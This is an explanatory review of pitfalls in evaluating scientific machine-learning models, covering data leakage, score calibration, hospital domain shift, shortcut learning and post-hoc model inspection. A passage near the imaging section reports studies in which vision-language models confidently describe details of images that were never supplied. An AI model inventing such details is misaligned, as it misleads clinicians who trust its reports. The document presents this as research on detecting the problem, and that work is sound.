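
Grimm, Azencott and colleagues (2015), in *The Evaluation of Tools Used to Predict the Impact of Missense Variants Is Hindered by Two Types of Circularity*, examined ten tools on five datasets. The more obvious type of circularity occurs when the same variant is in both the training and test data, and the other when the two sets contain different variants from the same protein. Suppose a test has 500 variants in known disease genes, 490 of them harmful, and 500 in other genes, 490 of them harmless. A tool that calls every variant in a disease gene harmful and every other variant harmless is right 98% of the time.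 But a doctor usually asks about a variant because it is in a disease gene, and this tool would call every such variant harmful. Grimm and colleagues found that such circularity could make the affected tools look like the best.

*Navigating the pitfalls of applying machine learning in genomics* (Whalen, Schreiber and colleagues, 2022) describes ways that information can leak between the training and test data. Related genes can sit on different chromosomes, so keeping whole chromosomes out of training does not always make the test independent. Information can also leak when researchers use all the data to choose or rescale the model's inputs before setting the test cases aside.

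The Critical Assessment of Genome Interpretation (CAGI) avoids most leakage by running blind tests on variants, much as CASP does for protein shapes. In a 2016 round, entrants predicted how well an enzyme called NAGLU would work with each of 163 missense variants, whose effects a company had measured but not published. Clark, Kasak and colleagues (2019), who assessed the entries, found that the best predictions had a correlation of 0.61 with the measurements. The top methods' predictions agreed more closely with one another than with the measurements, so the methods probably shared some of their errors. A blind test of enzyme activity also can't establish whether a variant causes disease, since a variant can weaken an enzyme without making anyone ill.

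### Turning a score into evidence

Doctors combine a model's score with other evidence, such as whether sick relatives have the variant. To do this properly, they need a likelihood ratio: how common a given result is among harmful variants, divided by how common it is among harmless ones. Suppose 10% of 1,000 variants are harmful, and a certain range of scores contains 56.1% of the harmful ones but only 3% of the harmless ones. The likelihood ratio is 56.1 / 3, or 18.7. The range contains about 56 harmful variants and 27 harmless ones, so a variant in it has a 67.5% chance of being harmful. Bayes' rule gives the same answer using odds:

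- prior odds: 0.10 / 0.90 = 0.111
- updated odds: 0.111 × 18.7 = 2.08
- updated probability: 2.08 / 3.08 = 67.5%

The 18.7 comes from Tavtigian, Greenblatt and colleagues (2018), who assigned numbers to the verbal grades of evidence in American clinical guidelines. They set "very strong" evidence at a ratio of 350 and made each lower grade the square root of the one above. Further evidence multiplies the odds again, so strong evidence plus moderate evidence (a ratio of 4.33) raises the probability to 90%, the threshold for calling a variant "likely pathogenic". Multiplying is valid only if the pieces of evidence are independent, so a doctor should not count two models that learned from the same data separately.

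The 2015 guidelines counted computer predictions only as "supporting" evidence, the weakest grade. Pejaver, Byrne and colleagues (2022), in *Calibration of computational tools for missense variant pathogenicity classification*, tested whether some scores justified a higher grade. They collected classified variants from ClinVar, removed those in a tool's training data, and estimated the share of harmful variants near each score. They used a prior of 4.41%, their estimate for rare missense variants in disease genes, instead of 10%. A lower prior requires stronger evidence to reach the same conclusion. The last column gives their thresholds for REVEL, a widely used tool that combines the scores of several others.

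| Grade | Ratio with 10% prior | Ratio with 4.41% prior | REVEL score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supporting | 2.08 | 2.41 | 0.644 |
| Moderate | 4.33 | 5.79 | 0.773 |
| Strong | 18.7 | 33.5 | 0.932 |
| Very strong | 350 | 1,124 | not reached |

An opaque score can therefore count as strong evidence even if no one can explain it. But the score needed for a given grade of evidence may be well above the threshold a model's developers chose. AlphaMissense labels a variant "likely pathogenic" from a score of 0.564. When Bergquist, Stenton and colleagues (2025) applied Pejaver's method to it, a score had to reach about 0.79 to count even as supporting evidence. The developers had chosen their threshold so that 90% of the ClinVar variants above it were harmful. That 90% is an average over all higher scores, and harmful variants make up a far larger share of ClinVar than the 4.41% used as the prior.

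The calibration also averages over many genes, so the same score may mean something different in a particular gene. It uses ClinVar's classifications as ground truth, although laboratories may have based some of them partly on older prediction scores.

### Predicting gene activity

Models such as Enformer, a predecessor of AlphaGenome, learn to predict gene activity from the letters of the reference genome. Developers test them on stretches of DNA kept out of training, and they do well. A doctor or drug developer is more likely to ask why the same gene is more active in one person than in another. Here is an invented example of how a model can pass the first test and fail the second:

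| Gene | Measured, Ann | Measured, Ben | Predicted, Ann | Predicted, Ben |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 110 | 105 | 98 |
| B | 40 | 44 | 42 | 38 |
| C | 5 | 6 | 6 | 5 |

The model puts the three genes in the right order for both people, and its predictions are close to the measurements. But whenever Ben has more activity than Ann, it predicts more in Ann.

Two groups found something similar in real data. *Personal transcriptome variation is poorly explained by current genomic deep learning models* (Huang, Shuai and colleagues, 2023) compared four models' predictions from the personal DNA sequences of 421 people with gene activity in their blood-derived cells. *Benchmarking of deep neural networks for predicting personal gene expression from DNA sequence highlights shortcomings* (Sasse, Ng and colleagues, 2023) tested Enformer on brain tissue from 839 people. Enformer's predictions had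 a correlation of 0.58 with measured activity across genes, but for a typical gene the correlation across people was close to zero. About a third of the statistically significant correlations across people had the wrong sign. Simple linear formulas, fitted to each gene using data from many people, did better.

The models had learned mostly from differences between genes, which are large and involve thousands of letters. Two people's versions of one gene may differ in only a few letters that matter, and training on a single reference genome includes no examples of such differences. A test supports a claim only to the extent that it resembles the task the claim describes, so a score across genes is weak evidence of how well a model predicts differences between people, even if the test is large and free of leakage.

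Newer models have not clearly solved this. AlphaGenome is better than its predecessors at predicting whether a single variant raises or lowers a gene's activity, which is closer to predicting how gene activity differs between people. But when Google DeepMind announced the model in 2025, it said it had neither designed nor validated it for predictions from personal genomes. In *Fine-tuning sequence-to-expression models on personal genome and transcriptome data* (2024), Rastogi, Reddy and colleagues trained a model further on many people's DNA and gene activity. The model got better at predicting differences between people for the genes in that training, roughly matching the linear formulas, but not for other genes.

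### Beating a simple baseline

A score can also mislead when the task is easier than it looks. Biologists want to predict what happens to a cell when they switch a gene on or off, and several groups have trained large networks on data from millions of cells to do this. *Deep-learning-based gene perturbation effect prediction does not yet outperform simple linear baselines* (Ahlmann-Eltze, Huber and Anders, 2025) compared seven deep-learning models with methods that take a line or two of arithmetic.

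One experiment increased the activity of 100 genes one at a time and 124 pairs of genes together. The models could learn from all the single genes and half the pairs, then had to predict the effects of the other half. The simple method adds the two single effects on a logarithmic scale. For example, if one change doubles some gene's output and the other quadruples it, the method predicts that both together will multiply it by eight. It never uses data from pairs and cannot predict any interaction between the two genes, but none of the deep-learning models had a smaller error.

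The comparison measured average error over the 1,000 most active genes, most of which barely respond to any given change. This measure favours cautious predictions, and a model might do worse on it and still help find the few genes that respond strongly. But the models did not do well at finding interactions either, and none beat a baseline that predicted no change.

Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues also tested predictions for genes that nobody had altered in the training data. No deep-learning model consistently beat a guess based on the average effect of the other changes. A linear formula did better when it used information from other gene-altering experiments, but information from a large collection of undisturbed cells helped only slightly.

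## Why do medical imaging models fail at new hospitals?

A hospital that buys an imaging model usually supplied none of the training data, so its scanners, patients and labels may all differ from those the model was trained on.

*Causality matters in medical imaging* (2019) names several kinds of domain shift, three of which come up often. In an acquisition shift, the images change because the hospital uses a different scanner, resolution or protocol. In a prevalence shift, the disease becomes more or less common. In an annotation shift, the labels change meaning. For example, one hospital may label an X-ray "pneumonia" only when the radiologist diagnosed it, and another whenever the report mentions it as a possibility. Changing the model's decision threshold may be enough after a prevalence shift, but people may have to relabel images after an annotation shift.

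### The same test with fewer sick patients

Suppose a test has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 90%. Doctors want to know its positive predictive value, also called precision, which is the share of flagged patients who are ill. Here are the results for 1,000 patients:

| | Half are ill | 1% are ill |
|---|---|---|
| Ill patients flagged | 450 of 500 | 9 of 10 |
| Healthy patients flagged | 50 of 500 | 99 of 990 |
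| Positive predictive value | 450 / 500 = 90% | 9 / 108 = 8.3% |

Developers often include many ill patients in their test sets so that they have enough to measure sensitivity. The positive predictive values they report are then far too high for ordinary use, where fewer patients are ill.

Basar, Seker and colleagues (2026), in *Default-threshold operating-point validation of a commercial chest radiograph AI system*, tested a commercial product on 940 patients at four hospitals in Turkey and Bulgaria. Its positive predictive value for fluid around the lungs ranged from 14% to 89% across the hospitals, and the share of patients with the condition ranged from 4% to 33%. Given the product's overall sensitivity of 84% and specificity of 87%, the difference in prevalence alone would produce predictive values from about 23% to 76%. The rest of the spread arose because sensitivity and specificity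 also varied between the hospitals.

### A model that could recognise the hospital

Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, were the first to test systematically whether chest X-ray networks work at other hospitals. They used 158,323 X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) Clinical Center, Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, and a network of hospitals in Indiana. They trained one network on NIH images, one on Mount Sinai images and one on both, and measured the AUC on images from patients who were not in the training data:

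| Trained on | NIH | Mount Sinai | NIH and Mount Sinai pooled | Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 | 0.773 | 0.725 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.717 | 0.802 | 0.862 | 0.756 |
| Both | 0.733 | 0.805 | 0.931 | 0.815 |

The first two networks did worse at each other's hospital than at their own. Their scores in Indiana were not significantly lower than at their own hospitals, but Indiana had only 39 cases of pneumonia, too few to rule out a sizeable drop.

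The third network scored 0.931 on the two hospitals' images combined, but only 0.733 and 0.805 on the hospitals separately. The combined score was higher because the share of X-rays labeled as pneumonia differed so much between the hospitals. It was 34.2% at Mount Sinai and 1.2% at NIH, partly because most of Mount Sinai's patients were too ill to leave the ward for an X-ray and partly because its labels included possible cases. About nine in ten of the pneumonia images therefore came from Mount Sinai, and eight in ten of the others came from NIH. Ranking every Mount Sinai image above every NIH image, using no other information, gives an AUC of 0.861.

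A network can only do this if it can tell the hospitals apart, so Zech and colleagues trained one to identify where an image came from. It correctly identified 22,050 of 22,062 NIH images (99.95%) and 8,386 of 8,388 from Mount Sinai. One clue was a metal token that technicians place beside the patient to mark left or right, but most regions of an image were enough on their own to identify the hospital.

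They then tested whether networks exploit this. They assembled sets of 20,000 patients, half from Mount Sinai and half from NIH, and varied only how many of the pneumonia cases came from each hospital. When 5% of the patients from each hospital had pneumonia, the network's AUC was 0.739 on the pooled test images and 0.732 on images from Indiana. When the rates were 9.9% at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at NIH, the shortcut raised the AUC to 0.899 on the pooled images but lowered it to 0.641 in Indiana.

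### Chest drains and hidden subgroups

A model can also learn a shortcut when all its data come from one hospital. A pneumothorax, which is air trapped between the lung and the chest wall, can kill if untreated. Doctors treat it by inserting a chest drain, a tube that is easy to see on an X-ray. *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues, 2019) examined a network trained on the NIH images and found that 80% of the pneumothorax cases in the test set already had a drain. The network's AUC was 0.87 overall and 0.94 for cases with a drain, but only 0.77 for cases without one, which were the patients who still needed treatment.

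This is called hidden stratification, when one label covers several kinds of case and the test result is only an average across them. It can happen even when a model doesn't rely on a shortcut. Another network detected 98.1% of hip fractures overall but only 90.0% of the subtle ones, which made up 6% of the total.

### The COVID-19 models

The pandemic showed how common such problems were. For *Common pitfalls and recommendations for using machine learning to detect and prognosticate* (2020), Roberts, Driggs and colleagues searched for papers on models that diagnose COVID-19, or predict its course, from chest images. They found 2,212, excluded most as irrelevant or too poorly documented, and reviewed 61 in detail (62 in the version published in 2021). They judged none of the models to be of potential clinical use.

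Of the 61 papers, 47 tested their model only on data from the same source as the training data. Thirteen reported external validation, but one of these used a dataset that contained its training images. Several papers compared adults who had COVID-19 with children who did not, so a network could score well by telling adults from children. DeGrave and colleagues inspected some COVID-19 models and found that these models did rely on shortcuts.

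### What has changed since

Those three studies cover models built between about 2017 and 2020. More recent chest X-ray models often keep most of their ability to rank patients at new hospitals. In *Resolution-dependent self-supervised transfer in chest radiograph classification*, five versions lost 0.9 to 2.7 percentage points of AUC on images from other hospitals. The six radiology models in *Assessing the generalizability of artificial intelligence in radiology*, a 2025 review, all did slightly worse on external data, and the largest drops were often in specificity.

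Thresholds transfer much less reliably than rankings. Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026), in *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, trained two networks on the NIH images and tested them at Stanford and in Hanoi. One network's average AUC fell only from 0.857 to 0.824 at Stanford. But with the threshold chosen on NIH data, its sensitivity for fluid in the lungs fell from 42% to 0.8%, or one case out of 121, even though its AUC for that finding was still a reasonable 0.83. AUC depends only on the order of the scores, so if every score is lower at the new hospital, the order can stay the same while almost no patients reach the threshold.

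The same network's average AUC rose from 0.829 at NIH to 0.893 in Hanoi, probably because of an annotation shift, meaning that the two datasets were labeled differently. Five radiologists had agreed on the Hanoi labels, while software had extracted the NIH labels from written reports and made mistakes, so some of the network's apparent errors at NIH were probably errors in the labels. A model can therefore score higher on external data than on internal data just because the external labels are more accurate.

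Large failures still happen. In *Beyond Benchmark Scores*, Akhtar, Tanveer and Arshad (2026) trained a tuberculosis model that had an AUC of 0.999 on held-out images from its own dataset and 0.629 on each of two others. They also tested four ready-made models that accept both images and text, three medical and one general, on the same 200 tuberculosis X-rays with different comparison groups. When they replaced the healthy people in the comparison group with people who had other illnesses, a harder test and closer to the task most doctors face, the AUC fell by 0.075 to 0.306.

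### Leaving out hospitals, and scoring subgroups

The most direct check is to keep every image from at least one hospital out of training and test the model on those images. Developers should report the score for each hospital, as *TRIAGE*, a proposed set of reporting rules, recommends. A pooled score, such as Zech's 0.931, can hide differences between hospitals.

This check misses any shortcut that all the hospitals share. Doctors everywhere treat a pneumothorax with a drain, so a model that relies on drains may pass at every hospital and still fail in the emergency department, where patients may not have one yet. The left-out group can also be too small. *Image-Level Data Augmentation for Radiomics-Based Classification* describes a test that left out one scanner manufacturer and included only 13 patients. The AUC ranged from 0.30 to 0.88 depending on the version of the model, so the test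 was inconclusive.

Developers can look for the drain problem by scoring subgroups separately, but only if somebody has recorded the subgroup. *Beyond Metadata* (2026) points out that failures often fall in groups that the available records do not identify. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues tried three ways around this:

- Doctors can list the important subgroups in advance and label the test images accordingly. This takes a lot of work and misses any subgroup they don't think of.
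- A radiologist can look through the model's mistakes for a pattern. This is how they noticed the drains, but a rare subgroup may produce too few mistakes to form a visible pattern.
- Software can group the images by how the network represents them internally, and people can then inspect the groups with the most errors. For pneumothorax, 17% of the images in the high-error group had drains, compared with 84% in the low-error group. On X-rays of bones and joints, the same method did not separate the known subgroups.

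*Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026) gives a reason to expect the third method to miss differences between scanners. Training rewards a network for ignoring details that don't help it predict the label, so the network may represent images from two scanners similarly internally even if it makes more errors on images from one of them.

### Can the model read the scanner?

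Developers can also repeat Zech's experiment by training a second model to identify the hospital or scanner from the image. If it can't, the first model probably can't use that information as a shortcut either. The second model nearly always succeeds, but this shows only that the shortcut is available. Comparing the pooled AUC with the AUC within each hospital gives better evidence of whether the first model uses it.

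If each hospital has the same share of ill patients in the training data, as in Zech's balanced set, a model cannot improve its predictions by identifying the hospital. ATLAS physicists resampled their simulated jets for a similar reason. Balancing works only for the groups that developers think to balance. Zech and colleagues found that a network could tell Mount Sinai's wards from its emergency department without error, and pneumonia was more common on the wards (41.1% against 32.8%). The two departments used scanners from different manufacturers, and one stored its images with black and white reversed. The researchers discovered these differences only afterwards, by looking at the images.

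### Testing at the hospital that will use it

None of these checks involves the hospital that is about to use the model. *Development and Validation of Echocardiography Artificial Intelligence Models*, a 2025 review of heart-ultrasound models, reports growing calls for every site to run its own acceptance test first. The hospital runs the unchanged model on its own recent images and compares the outputs with diagnoses it trusts. *AI-Assisted Chest X-Ray Interpretation in Resource-Limited Settings* describes a Brazilian trial in which researchers first tried the models on 1,092 local X-rays. Sensitivity was 100% for pneumothorax but 55% for partial lung collapse.

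The hospital can use the same images to choose new thresholds, as Chapagai and colleagues recommend, or to train the model further. *From Classification to Localization and Clinical Validation* (2026), a study from Thailand, notes that its authors' earlier model recovered much of its lost performance after training on local data. Either way, the hospital must keep some images back for the test.

Acceptance tests for rare diseases require many images. If 1% of patients are ill, 1,000 X-rays contain about 10 cases. A model that finds nine of them has a measured sensitivity of 90%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 56% to almost 100%. With 100 cases and the same measured sensitivity, the interval would run from 82% to 95%, but this would take about 10,000 X-rays. A hospital can search its archive for extra cases, but must then recalculate the predictive value using the disease's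 actual prevalence among its patients.

A hospital testing a model locally also needs to decide which abnormalities count as ground truth. Basar and colleagues used CT scans to confirm what each patient had, but counted only the abnormalities that a radiologist could also see on the X-ray. Counting every abnormality on the CT scans would have made the product appear to miss more. Neither rule is wrong, but a hospital should know which one a published study used before comparing the study's figures with its own.

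### Watching for drift

An acceptance test reflects conditions at the hospital on the day of the test. *Bias Assessment and Data Drift Detection in Medical Image Analysis* (2024) lists changes that can follow, such as a new scanner or, in a pandemic, a new disease. Gradual change of this kind is called drift. Confirmed diagnoses may take months or never arrive, so hospitals often have to monitor what is immediately available, such as the images, the model's scores and the number of patients it flags.

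The number of patients a model flags can be a poor guide to how well it is working. At a hospital where 1% of patients are ill, the test from the table above flags 108 of every 1,000 patients. If its specificity falls to 80%, it flags 207, and staff will notice the extra false alarms. If its sensitivity falls by half, to 45%, it flags about 103 or 104, which is well within the normal variation between batches of 1,000, so the hospital wouldn't notice the missed diagnoses.

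Automatic detectors of unfamiliar inputs measure how far a new image lies from the training images, usually in the network's internal representation. They catch gross anomalies, but according to *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis*, they have trouble detecting subtle changes in how a hospital takes its images. Such changes can make a model less accurate without setting off an alarm. An alarm also doesn't prove that a model performs worse on the new images. Both of Chapagai and colleagues' networks ranked patients better on the Hanoi images than on the NIH ones, although the two sets differed in several ways.

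The model's own confidence helps a little in filtering out false flags. When Chapagai and colleagues kept only the half of the flags in which the model was more confident, the share of false ones fell by 6 to 14 percentage points at every hospital. Adding information from saliency maps, which mark the parts of an image that most influenced the output, made practically no difference. Monitoring therefore works best when radiologists also independently check a regular sample of cases, including some that the model did not flag.

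### Answering without the image

General vision-language models, which accept both images and text, can rely on clues in the question instead of the image. Changing hospitals would not reveal this shortcut, so researchers test for it by removing the image.

Gu, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Readiness*, gave six models diagnostic puzzles from the New England Journal of Medicine. GPT-5 scored 80.9% with the images and 67.6% without. A written case history contains real evidence, and a doctor could also make a good guess from it, so the researchers picked out 175 questions that clinicians agreed nobody could answer without the image. On these, GPT-5 scored 66.3% with the image and 37.7% without it. Random guessing would give 20%. GPT-4o scored only 3.4% without the image, mostly because it declined to answer, which is the right response but counts as an error.

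Models may also fail to mention that an image is missing. In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) asked models about images that weren't attached. The leading models of late 2025, including GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, confidently described details of the missing image more than 60% of the time on average. Across six benchmarks, four such models kept 70% to 80% of their normal accuracy without the images. The researchers then trained a small text-only model on the questions from a large chest X-ray benchmark, without the X-rays. On held-out questions, still without X-rays, it beat all the leading models and outperformed radiologists by more than 10% on average.

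Replacing the image is more informative than removing it because the model still receives an image. In *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image*, Lotfinia, Ziegelmayer and colleagues (2026) asked yes-or-no questions about X-rays, then swapped in another patient's X-ray. One medical model, LLaVA-Med-7B, answered yes to everything. Four of the eight systems clearly used the image, and one of those was an image-only classifier included for comparison. Even these four changed only 48% to 60% of their correct answers when the swap reversed the right answer, and they changed 18% to 26% when it stayed the same.

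A swap can't expose a shortcut inside the image, since an X-ray of a pneumothorax usually also shows a chest drain. To test for such shortcuts, Lotfinia and colleagues blacked out the region where a radiologist had marked the abnormality. The four systems changed between 6% and 34% of their correct answers. Some X-rays had a second marked region that stayed visible, but the range was still just 7% to 38% among X-rays with only one.

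## What is learned by opening the model afterwards?

A post-mortem is an inspection of a trained model, after its results are in, to find what it relied on. Researchers do one mainly because they suspect the model uses a shortcut, want to confirm that it uses a mechanism they already understand, or hope it has picked up a mechanism that nobody has described. How much evidence they need depends on the reason. Experiments on the model can establish that it uses a shortcut, but inspecting it cannot by itself establish a new mechanism, because that is a fact about cells or particles.

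### Saliency maps and integrated gradients

The simplest saliency maps show each pixel's influence by its gradient, which measures how fast the model's output changes as that pixel gets brighter. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) explain in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* how the gradient can miss an input's influence. Suppose a model has one input, x, and its output rises from 0 to 1 as x rises from 0 to 1, then stays at 1. At x = 2, a small change in x has no effect, so the gradient is zero, even though x is the only reason the output is 1 instead of 0.

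Their alternative, integrated gradients, compares the input with a baseline, such as a completely black image. It follows a straight line from the baseline b to the input x and averages the gradients along the way:

creditᵢ = (xᵢ − bᵢ) × ∫₀¹ [∂F/∂xᵢ at the point b + α(x − b)] dα.

F is the model's output, and α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the input. In the example, with a baseline of 0, the gradient is 1 for the first half of the line and 0 for the second, so its average is 0.5 and the credit for x is 2 × 0.5 = 1. The credits for all the inputs always add up to F(x) − F(b), the total change in the output from the baseline b.

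There can still be several reasonable ways to divide that total. Take a model with two inputs whose output is the smaller of the two, and give it x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 3, so that the output is 1. On the straight line from (0, 0), x₁ is always the smaller, so it gets all the credit. The Shapley-Shubik method, which comes from the economics of cost sharing, raises one input at a time and averages over the possible orders. The output rises only when the second input goes up, so each input gets half. Sundararajan and colleagues admit that preferring one answer to the other is somewhat subjective. The baseline matters too:

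| Method | Baseline | Credit for x₁ | Credit for x₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | (0, 0) | 1 | 0 |
| Shapley-Shubik | (0, 0) | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Integrated gradients | (1, 0) | 0 | 1 |

The model and the input are the same in every row. In the last row, x₂ gets all the credit because x₁ already has its final value at that baseline.

Sundararajan and colleagues defended integrated gradients as the only method of its type to meet a short list of reasonable requirements. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) reports that other researchers later found counterexamples to this claim, and offers four corrected lists. These results do not determine which baseline a radiologist should use.

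### Markers on COVID-19 X-rays

Examining models after training has been most convincing at exposing shortcuts. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, trained networks in the same way as recent papers on the disease. The COVID-19 images came from a public collection of 408 X-rays taken from journal figures and websites, while the other images came from a single American hospital. Any consistent difference between the two sources therefore predicted the disease perfectly. On X-rays from Spain, the networks lost half of their predictive performance. Using simpler networks did not help, nor did counting only the Spanish patients whose X-rays showed signs of COVID-19 to a radiologist.

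To find out what the networks were using, DeGrave and colleagues made saliency maps with a version of integrated gradients that averages over many baselines, here X-rays of people without COVID-19. The maps sometimes highlighted the lungs, but they also highlighted the left and right markers, the edges of the image and the shoulders. The team then trained other networks to turn negative X-rays into convincing positive ones and the reverse. These networks altered the lungs, much as a radiologist would expect, but they often also altered the markers and borders.

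The team tested these suspicions by editing X-rays. When they swapped the markers between one positive and one negative image, the network's predicted odds of COVID-19 rose about a millionfold for the negative image and fell by a factor of about 280 for the positive one. As a control, they swapped 1,000 random patches of the same size. Four of these had a larger effect than the markers on the negative image, and none did on the positive one. Moving the shoulders in a negative image to the top corners, closer to where they appeared in positive images, multiplied the odds by about 700.

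These figures come from individual images, so they show that the shortcuts exist but not how much each contributed to the networks' overall performance. The Spanish test had already shown that something was wrong, and inspection identified likely causes. Inspection also showed that networks could recognise a patient's sex, and whether the X-ray beam had entered from the front or the back, nearly as well at new hospitals as at the original ones, so a model that used either as a shortcut might pass an external test.

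Researchers can also search a dataset for shortcuts before anyone trains a diagnostic model on it. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* describes detectors that each pick up one property of an image, such as sharpness or contrast. If a detector can separate positive X-rays from negative ones, a diagnostic model could learn to rely on the same property. The detectors found sharpness and contrast shortcuts in COVIDx, a dataset assembled by computer scientists, but found neither in three datasets curated by medical professionals. This method can miss shortcuts based on properties that no existing detector covers.

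### Beans and beer

Brandon Hill, Frances Koback and Peter Schilling trained networks to predict from knee X-rays whether people avoided refried beans or beer, as Dartmouth Health's *AI thought X-rays of your knees show if you drink beer* describes. Health Imaging's *How AI 'cheating' could impact algorithm reliability* reports an AUC of 0.63 for beans and 0.73 for beer.

The networks probably relied on differences between clinics and X-ray machines. In *Algorithmic shortcutting in medical image analysis*, Koback, Hill and colleagues (2024) trained a network on the same collection of X-rays to identify the clinic, which it did with over 95% accuracy, and patients differed considerably between clinics. When the team removed clues such as the clinic and the machine's manufacturer, the networks picked up others. The correlations may well hold on new X-rays from the same clinics, but they aren't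 evidence that drinking beer changes the knee.

Saliency maps accompanied these predictions too, and *Artificial stupidity or logimorphism?* calls them spurious. The researchers knew without the maps that there was a shortcut, because the task was absurd. If the networks had used the same clues to predict something plausible, such as which patients would later need surgery, neither the AUC nor a highlighted knee joint would have revealed the shortcut.

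### A cue that nobody found

Even a thorough inspection of a model can fail. In *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022) trained networks to predict patients' self-reported race from medical images, which radiologists generally believed was impossible. On chest X-rays from other hospitals, the networks' AUC was between 0.91 and 0.98.

The team then tried to find the cue. Body-mass index alone gave an AUC of 0.55, and the patients' diagnoses gave at most 0.61. Combining age, sex, disease and body build gave about 0.65. Clipping the brightest pixels, to remove information about bone density, made little difference. The networks still worked on images filtered so heavily that the radiologists could not tell they were X-rays, and one ninth of an image was usually almost as good as the whole. Covering the regions that saliency maps highlighted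 lowered the AUC, but never below 0.67. Disease may have played some part, since a network trained on data with equal disease rates scored only 0.75. Gichoya and colleagues concluded that they could not isolate any feature responsible.

A saliency map is poorly suited to this kind of cue. It can show where information is, but here the information was nearly everywhere. Knowing the location also does little to identify the feature the model used, since a highlighted patch of lung could matter for its texture, brightness or shape.

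The result does not hold for every kind of image. In *Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging*, networks predicted age and sex well from heart ultrasound, but they predicted race less accurately and did not generalize well to other institutions. The researchers attribute the networks' limited success to known differences between the patient groups.

Even without knowing which cue in the images reveals race, hospitals can check whether a diagnostic model makes more errors for some groups than others. Gichoya and colleagues recommend measuring its performance separately by race, sex and age. These measurements would not show how to remove the information about race from the images, and the researchers doubt that anyone can.

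### Building familiar physics into a network

Physicists had a good idea of what information GN2 ought to use, and they built part of the inspection into its training. Besides its main task of classifying the jet, GN2 learns to assign each track to one of seven origins, such as the decay of a particle containing a bottom quark, and to predict which tracks start from the same point, or vertex. The simulation supplies the correct answers.

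In simulated jets, GN2 identified 84% of the tracks that came from bottom-quark decays, and 84% of the tracks it assigned to such decays came from them. The masses calculated from its groups of tracks for the decaying particles agreed well with the simulated truth, although nobody had trained it on mass. When the ATLAS Collaboration trained versions with neither side task, the rejection of charm and light jets fell by up to 30%, but restoring one task recovered most of the loss.

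This shows that GN2 contains information physicists recognise, and that learning it improves the classification. It is weaker evidence of how GN2 reaches a particular score. The jet classifier shares its internal layers with the side tasks, but it may use other information in those layers. The versions trained without side tasks also kept at least 70% of their rejection. Physicists could test more directly whether the classifier uses the vertex information by disrupting that information inside the network and measuring how the scores change. A separate analysis with integrated gradients found that angles and the tracks' impact parameters, relative to their errors, were particularly influential. That is reassuring, but GN2 learned its side tasks from simulation too, so physicists still have to calibrate it on real collisions.

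### Translating a network into readable quantities

Physicists can also use a network to guide them in building a model they understand. Faucett, Thaler and Whiteson (2020), in *Mapping Machine-Learned Physics into a Human-Readable Space*, tried this with a network that separates jets made by W bosons from ordinary jets in simulated collisions. The network, which worked from images of the jets, had an AUC of 0.9531. A smaller network that used only six quantities designed by physicists, such as the jet's mass, reached 0.9504. Faucett and colleagues wanted a seventh quantity that would make up the difference.

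They compared models by taking one W jet and one ordinary jet at a time and checking whether both models ranked the pair the same way. The share of pairs on which they agree is the average decision ordering. The search had three steps:

1. Collect the pairs that the image network and the six-quantity model rank differently.
2. Score 7,545 candidate formulas by how often each one ranks those pairs as the image network does.
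3. Add the best formula to the six quantities and retrain the small model.

They could have skipped the image network and searched directly for formulas that ranked pairs correctly. In a related test, that search stalled at an AUC of about 0.951. It kept concentrating on pairs that even the best possible classifier ranks wrongly, because some W jets closely resemble ordinary jets.

The winning formula gives extra weight to energetic particles and is zero unless the jet has particles in at least three directions. This makes physical sense, because a W boson decays into two quarks, so its jets mostly have two prongs. Adding the formula as a seventh quantity raised the small model's AUC to 0.9528, which matches the image network's within the uncertainty.

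The small model had caught up with the image network by getting different pairs right, however, rather than by becoming a copy of it. Before the addition, the two models disagreed on about 29 pairs in 1,000. The network's lead in AUC amounted to 2.7 pairs in 1,000, so it must have been right on about 16 of the 29 and the small model on about 13. Afterwards they still disagreed on about 29, but each was right on about half of them.

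The winning formula was not the only possible explanation either. Counting the image cells that contained energy raised the AUC to 0.9525, and physicists already used that count to tell quark jets from gluon jets. Faucett and colleagues suggest that a better description of either the W jets or the ordinary ones will close the gap. Physicists therefore cannot conclude that the image network uses the winning formula. They may not need to, because they can use the seven-quantity model instead and calibrate each input separately.

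### From a pattern in a network to a pattern in a cell

The best evidence for a new mechanism comes from an experiment outside the model. *Base-resolution models of transcription-factor binding reveal soft motif syntax* (Avsec, Weilert and colleagues, 2021) reports such an experiment with a network called BPNet. Transcription factors are proteins that help control genes by binding to short patterns in DNA, called motifs. BPNet takes 1,000 letters of mouse DNA and predicts how strongly four of these proteins bind at each position.

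The team calculated how much each DNA letter contributed to the predictions, using a method related to integrated gradients, and grouped the recurring high-scoring stretches into motifs. They also gave BPNet artificial sequences with two motifs at different distances. One protein, Nanog, tended to bind at sites spaced about 10.5 letters apart, which is one turn of the DNA helix. Some interactions between proteins also seemed to be one-sided. A nearby Sox2 motif increased Nanog's predicted binding much more than a Nanog motif increased Sox2's.

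Editing BPNet's input shows only what BPNet computes, so the team also used the gene-editing tool CRISPR to disrupt motifs in the DNA of living mouse stem cells, then measured binding again. The results supported the one-directional effect. A few edited sites cannot show how often the effect occurs across the genome, but the evidence for it at those sites no longer depends on BPNet.

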